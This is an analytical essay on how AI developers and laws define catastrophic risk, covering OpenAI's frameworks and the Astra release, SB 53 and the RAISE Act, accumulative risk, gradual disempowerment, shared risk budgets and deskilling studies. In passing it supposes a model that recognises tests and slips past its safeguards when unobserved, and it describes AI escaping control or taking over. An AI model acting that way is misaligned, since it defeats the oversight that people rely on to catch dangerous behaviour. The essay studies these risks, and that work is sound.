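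In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds this argument entirely unpersuasive. He agrees that society has to respond to many of these risks, but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking them. The framework's first version set a critical threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Such a model could help a would-be dictator take power without violence. Criteria that exclude persuasion may therefore leave out a route to an absorbing outcome, even though most uses of persuasion come nowhere near causing one.

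On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a critical model is one that creates an unprecedented kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks and would extend the framework to cover its new safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the existing text dated from 2023.

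OpenAI kept using the existing framework in the meantime. On 1 September it classed Astra as critical and judged that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It then released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which its safety report (OpenAI, 2026) called the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documents before continuing advanced training, and said a framework to codify these practices was still in progress.

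OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The document explains how OpenAI contains and monitors its models but doesn't give a new list of the risks that count, so the five criteria of April 2025 seem to be the latest the company has published.

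OpenAI applied two different standards of probability to Astra. The possibility that the model might have critical abilities was enough for OpenAI to add extra protection, which is reasonable because protection is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a model. The company estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. To release the model, however, OpenAI needed to judge only that the remaining risk was small enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule against any chance of severe harm would have blocked its release because of the other 8.5%. OpenAI relied on further layers of protection and on its own judgement of what was sufficient, for which the framework sets no numerical threshold.

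### What the law counts as a catastrophe

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an application of the Preparedness Framework, which "remains the foundation" of the company's approach. The governance framework adds harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, though OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The severe harms it covers include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident.

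Those figures closely follow the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on an advanced model will materially contribute to a large loss. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An amendment to the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, uses almost the same words. Both laws count serious injuries, whereas OpenAI's version refers only to deaths.

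The loss must also come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human involvement, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

Lawmakers could have drawn the line elsewhere. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, as Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* explains. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard than California's. The final version, summarised in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, has the lower threshold of 50 people and the wording about a foreseeable and material risk.

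| Rule | Harm that counts | How likely it must be | Role of irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Plausible, with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | One way to meet one of five criteria |
| OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Foreseeable and material | None in the definition |
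| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Foreseeable and material | None in the definition |
| RAISE bill of June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | A probable consequence | None in the definition |

These laws don't ban every model that carries a material risk. The main duties under SB 53 are to publish a safety framework, report assessments of catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers (ZwillGen, 2025). A vague standard of probability causes less trouble here than in the weak absorbing-state test. A developer loses some staff time if it assesses a risk that turns out to be negligible, whereas everyone loses whatever good a useful model would have done if a government forbids it because of such a risk.

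The legal definitions cover many harms that the absorbing-state test excludes, since humanity could recover from an accident that killed 51 people. But they may also exclude an absorbing outcome, because AI systems could gradually take over decisions until humans had no real influence, and there might never be a single incident with 51 victims or a billion dollars of damage. The ten suicides a year in the companion-app example would not meet the definitions either, because they would be separate events, and an app that encouraged them might not have done anything on the list.

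Both laws also apply to the developers of the most powerful models, and SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A shop that builds a help page on somebody else's model is not such a developer. The laws can apply to publishing the weights of a very powerful model or using one inside a laboratory, because their definitions cover developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it.

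### Leaving ordinary harms to other rules

Defenders of a narrow test can reply that it was meant for ruin, not for refunds and deleted files. Courts can award compensation, consumer law can keep dangerous products off the market, and regulators can weigh costs against benefits. On this view, the test works as intended even if it adds nothing to the assessment of a help-page chatbot.

Lawmakers already divide the work roughly this way. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act's focus on catastrophic risk with most other state AI laws and bills, which deal with issues like bias and discrimination. ZwillGen mentions proposals on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Companies do something similar with their products. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)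 describes changes to OpenAI's research safeguards and also mentions a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 with stronger protections and optional parental controls. A single rule would probably serve neither problem well, because protecting a lonely teenager requires knowledge of adolescents and product design, while containing a research model requires knowledge of computer security.

The reply works well for the chatbot because Moffatt lost a modest sum, a tribunal could establish what had happened, and the airline could pay. It works fairly well for the coding agent too, if the victim and the supplier have agreed who pays for lost data.

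The defence of the narrow test is less convincing for the companion app, because a lawsuit like Garcia's comes after a death that no payment can undo. Consumer law can address this by requiring safety checks before a product goes on sale, as governments do with medicines. But the defence then depends on such rules existing for companion apps. Until a proposed law passes, the narrow test leaves a risk that someone else has to address.

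Liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the responsible company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion publishes a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected liability is only $10 million, or 1% of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance might cover part of the difference, though no ordinary insurer could pay a trillion dollars. A pandemic that killed five million people would also be too large for any court to remedy, but not absorbing for humanity. OpenAI's framework and the two state laws are most useful for harms of this size, which they can cover only because they don't require the outcome to be absorbing.

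Cost-benefit analysis can deal with such harms before they occur, but only if it accounts for how hard they are to undo. A regulator deciding whether to allow the publication of model weights this year should place some value on waiting until next year, when more is known, because published weights can't be withdrawn. The weak version of the test allows this, but the strong version gives extra weight to difficulty of repair only when the outcome is absorbing. Someone who holds the strong version therefore can't consistently leave these harms to cost-benefit analysis, because the analysis would have to count the options that publication removes.

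The division of labour is therefore a reason to keep the test for ruin narrow, provided that nobody treats a pass as permission to deploy. A company could truthfully report that its companion app has no credible route to causing human extinction, and parents would still need to know whether the app was safe for their children.

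## When many small deployments add up

People who apply a rule to one deployment at a time can approve every deployment and still drift into a state they cannot leave. A government might hand twenty jobs to AI systems over the years, beginning with tax assessments and benefit claims and ending with the power grid and the police. If each handover cuts the chance that people could take back control, should they ever need to, by 5%, then no single handover is absorbing, since each leaves 95% of the previous chance. But a chance that starts at 100% falls to about 60% after ten handovers and about 36% (0.95²⁰) after twenty, and would be about 0.6% after a hundred.

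The strict absorbing-state test gives no reason to stop at any point in this series, because the chance of taking back control never reaches zero. A limit on the probability of ruin can also miss the problem if it is applied to each handover separately. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a crisis that ruins humanity unless people take back control. The first handover then adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of ruin, or one in 2,000, and each later one adds less. Each of the twenty would be within a limit of one in 1,000, but together they add 0.64 percentage points, more than six times that limit.

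### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive route is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to make paperclips. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh thinks most writing on existential risk focuses on the decisive route, and quotes Toby Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event".

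Her main example is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

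A society with more trust and spare capacity might have survived the same attack. If the attack had a one in 10,000 chance of causing permanent collapse in a resilient society and a one in 100 chance in the weakened one, the earlier disruptions would account for 99% of the risk. Yet the systems behind those disruptions could each have been incapable of causing a blackout, so someone assessing them one at a time would have found no way for any of them to lead to ruin.

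One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that its effects would be permanent. The 2040 story still needs a reason why the survivors could never rebuild.

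Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers have yet to develop and validate models for this, but argues that the complexity is real and that regulators who ignore it would fail to see the risks. She proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

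### Gradual disempowerment

Humans might lose control without any triggering event. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in the conference version of "Gradual Disempowerment" that incremental improvements in AI could undermine human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system tries to seize power. These systems serve people partly because they need people to run them. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, they need people less, and voting and consumer choice may no longer be enough to keep them serving people.

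A firm that keeps people in jobs that machines do better and more cheaply will lose business to its rivals. When firms replace these workers, the workers lose their wages and bargaining power. Managers have a similar reason to hand decisions over to machines, since waiting for human approval slows a company down.

AI systems could come to produce most of the stories, news and arguments that people encounter, and provide much of their companionship. A movement that stopped its followers from working or feeding themselves used to die out with them. AI systems could keep such a movement going, so the harm its ideas did to followers would no longer make those ideas disappear.

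A state that raises its revenue from AI companies and staffs its offices with AI depends less on its citizens. A strike achieves little if nobody needs the strikers' work. AI-run security forces could also put down a revolt where human soldiers might have refused.

These losses can reinforce one another. People with less money have less political influence, and a government that depends on AI companies has less reason to tax them on the public's behalf. Kulveit's follow-up essay, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, accepts that states can regulate economies and that culture can influence states. But it argues that people who propose such remedies often forget that the institution they rely on is also becoming less dependent on humans, and that each intervention strains it further.

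In a set of rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) finds the economic step unconvincing. Wages might disappear, but humans would still own the capital, AI systems could invest it for them, and governments could tax the AI systems' earnings. Most people might lose their power to a small group of owners and officials, but that group would still be human. Davidson guesses that a world in which *everyone* loses power, despite technically aligned AI, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

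Defenders of the argument reply that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control. The British government collects taxes in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how it spends them. People who live on investments also depend heavily on the state to protect their property, because they have no wages to fall back on if they lose it. These are reasonable doubts about ownership, but the royal example fits awkwardly with a theory of peaceful drift, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution.

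Davidson also argues that people can respond to gradual problems as they emerge, with a better understanding of them and more capable AI to help. This may be the best reply to the whole argument, but it assumes that people will still be able to respond after waiting. In the example of the twenty handovers, a public that became alarmed after the tenth would already have lost 40% of its chance of taking control back.

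In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team for modelling only feedback that makes things worse. People resist technologies that threaten them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI use. Countries with different institutions will also adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

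Even modest resistance could change the result considerably. If people won back a tenth of the missing chance after every handover, the chance would level off at about 69% instead of falling towards zero. But they might not win it back. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and expects that people whose livelihoods depend on AI might organise to defend it.

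The online essay *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* makes a different criticism, that Kulveit's team overestimates how well institutions serve people today. If so, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit's team supposes, but also weaker means of correcting course.

### A shared risk budget

No single actor is responsible for gradual loss of control, and no single event defines it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the response must therefore happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. There could also be a rule for developers that limits the total risk and divides that limit among deployments.

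If society accepts a 1% chance of ruin from AI per century, and there are 1,000 significant deployments a year, an equal share for each is

0.01 / (1,000 × 100) = 0.0000001

or one in ten million. An internal research project with a one in 1,000 chance of causing ruin would use up a tenth of the century's budget on its own. A help-page chatbot might need almost none of its share, so a regulator could reassign the rest to riskier projects with larger benefits. The addition is safe even when the risks are connected, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities.

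It is hard to show that a deployment is within its share. After n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a rate below one in ten million would therefore take 30 million trials without a failure, or 82 years at a thousand trials a day. The failure would also end the trials. If it meant human extinction, a clean record would be weak evidence, as the Earth's long survival is, because nobody would be left to observe a record that included the failure.

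Testers could instead study the separate steps that lead to ruin. If ruin requires three safeguards to fail, each with a chance of one in 216, the combined chance is about one in ten million. About 650 trials of each safeguard without a failure would be enough to support its figure. But multiplying the three chances is valid only if the failure of one safeguard doesn't make the others more likely to fail. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the model can recognise tests and get past all three safeguards when it isn't being tested, the risk is at least a thousand times the deployment's share.

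There is also no agreed figure to replace the 1%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent proposals to adapt risk analysis methods from nuclear power and aviation to the most advanced AI. But it finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, and it lists setting risk criteria and deciding how much risk to accept among the open problems, which it aims to identify rather than solve. The company and statutory thresholds now in use specify how large a harm must be, not how much total risk developers may create between them.

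### Deployments that fail together

Deployments of the same model can share a flaw. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision processes.

If ten regional power grids are each run by an AI system with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given week, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same week is 10⁻²⁰. A region in trouble can then almost always get help from its neighbours. If the grids all use the same model, there might be a one in 1,000 chance each week that a single flaw shuts them all down at once. Each operator would still measure a 1% failure rate, so no one could detect the difference by assessing a single grid.

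Correlation can also reduce the total risk. A thousand independent deployments, each with a one in ten million chance of causing ruin by itself, have a combined risk of about one in 10,000. If they were copies that could only fail together, the combined risk would be one in ten million. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the risk when one failure is enough for ruin, but can greatly underestimate it when ruin takes many failures at once.

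When ruin takes many deployments, it is also unclear how much of the risk belongs to each. The first of the twenty handovers lowers the chance of regaining control by five percentage points and the twentieth by only 1.9, although each reduces it by the same proportion. A sharp threshold would make the split even more uneven. If people could easily take back control from fourteen systems but not from fifteen, the fifteenth handover would account for the entire loss and the first fourteen for none of it. A regulator would have to decide how to divide the joint effect among the deployments before counting it against anyone's budget.

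### Protecting the means of recovery

Another way to repair the test is to judge a deployment by how much it raises the chance of eventually entering an absorbing state, including by making recovery harder. In the four-state world, a damaged civilisation had a 50% chance of recovering each decade. If that chance falls to 25%, and the chance of staying damaged rises to match, a functioning world's probability of eventual ruin rises from 35.4% to 41.9%. This 6.5-point increase occurs before any collapse and is almost as large as the seven-point increase that a collapse causes.

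This approach can distinguish two deployments that do the same job. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A city could let AI run its water supply but keep the manual valves, the staff who know how to use them and the right to change supplier. Another city might save money by giving up all three, and its water supply would work just as well until something went wrong.

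Many of these things are easy to test, unlike a one in ten million chance of ruin. The city can switch the system off for a day and see whether the staff can cope. It can count the people who still know the manual procedure and time how long they take to restore service. If a drill fails, the city learns about the weakness while there is still time to fix it.

However, keeping people in practice can lead to worse results. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, cites research since the 1950s in which statistical prediction outperformed human judgement in some fields. If an AI system diagnoses a disease more accurately than doctors do, reserving some patients for unaided doctors means some of them will get worse care. Davidson argues that it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand control to AI that was well aligned and more competent than humans. Protecting the ability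 to recover is therefore most valuable when people can't yet tell whether the system deserves their trust.

### Do people lose the ability to cope?

Short experiments suggest that using AI for a task can quickly make people worse at doing it alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who used an AI assistant for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had one. Because assignment was random, the AI probably caused the difference. But a drop after such brief use may reflect lost motivation more than lost skill, and it could fade just as quickly.

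In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. In the third phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The cost of asking for help varied at random, but participants chose whether to ask, so weaker players may simply have asked more often.

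In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer, such as adenomas, and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a longer study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of those they did without AI. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

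Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The inexperienced doctors did no worse afterwards, but they were also gaining experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

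*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, calls the evidence on lost skills inconsistent. The two studies may conflict less than they seem. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are statistically compatible both with no fall and with a fall to about 23%, which is close to the Polish figure. The Polish doctors were also still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors might pay less attention while they are used to having AI help, then recover once they know it has gone.

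*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, warns that each decision to delegate a task to AI may be reasonable, but together they can erode the skill. The proposed remedy is straightforward in principle, which is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. This can reverse the loss for a surgeon who used to be good at an operation. It works less well for a hospital whose younger surgeons never learned the operation and whose older ones have retired, because nobody is left to teach it.

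There is little direct evidence of how long lost skills take to return, and none of these studies measured whether a whole society could take back a function it had delegated. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to fill the gap with a model. H is human capability and D is the share of tasks that people delegate, both between zero and one. Capability changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

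The first part represents learning, which requires practice and is easier for people who already have some skill. The second represents forgetting. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε, which is 0.01, lets people relearn after losing all their skill. In a second equation, delegation grows whenever the AI is better than the people.

In simulations, people's capability falls steeply once the AI reaches about 85% of the level of a human expert. Park and colleagues call complete dependence a near-absorbing state, with a recovery time of roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α. But in their equation, people recover much faster if they stop delegating altogether. Starting from zero, they regain half of full capability after about 4.6/α, because each bit of learning makes the next bit easier. People stay dependent mainly because the AI is better than they are, so they keep using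 it and have little immediate reason to stop delegating.

Park and colleagues recommend regular practice. In their simulation, making people do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability than the baseline. But the right amount depends heavily on how fast people learn and forget. With the values Park and colleagues fitted to mathematics scores in 15 countries, a fixed 20% share of practice would leave capability at about 4% of its maximum in the long run, while a 50% share would leave it at about 70%.

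Those values are doubtful. The model uses internet adoption to represent delegation, and school results changed over the same two decades for many other reasons, including the pandemic. Park and colleagues also fitted the speed of forgetting separately for medicine, aviation and other fields, using one observed decline for each. They admit that such a fit has no degrees of freedom, so it would have matched the data whether or not the model was right.

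### From a line to an estimate

If we judge deployments by their effect on recovery, the absorbing state is still the outcome to avoid, but there is no longer a sharp line between deployments that threaten recovery and those that don't. Almost every useful tool weakens some skill. Calculators made people worse at long division, so a rule against any loss of recovery capacity would forbid them, which brings back the triviality objection. Somebody has to estimate how much each loss matters and decide how much loss is too much.

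The limit also has to apply to the total loss. If each handover were allowed to cut the chance of taking back control by up to 5%, all twenty would pass, as before. A government could instead require that the chance never fall below 90%. It could then make two such handovers, which would leave 90.25%, but not a third unless it first regained some of the lost ability, for example by training staff or buying a second system from another supplier. This limits the accumulated loss without requiring anyone to divide the blame between deployments.

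But nobody can measure that 90% directly. Drills can show that a city's staff can run the water supply for a day. That is some evidence that they could do it for a year, and much weaker evidence that a country could take back its economy from AI systems that resisted. The figure would be a judgement informed by tests, and choosing 90% over 80% would mean deciding how much safety is worth.

A sharper rule for the extreme case is never to remove the last working means of switching a system off or replacing it. This rule needs no estimate of the chance of ruin, and an inspector could often check whether it had been followed. But it would come too late for the government with twenty handovers, which could follow it and still be left with a 36% chance of taking back control.
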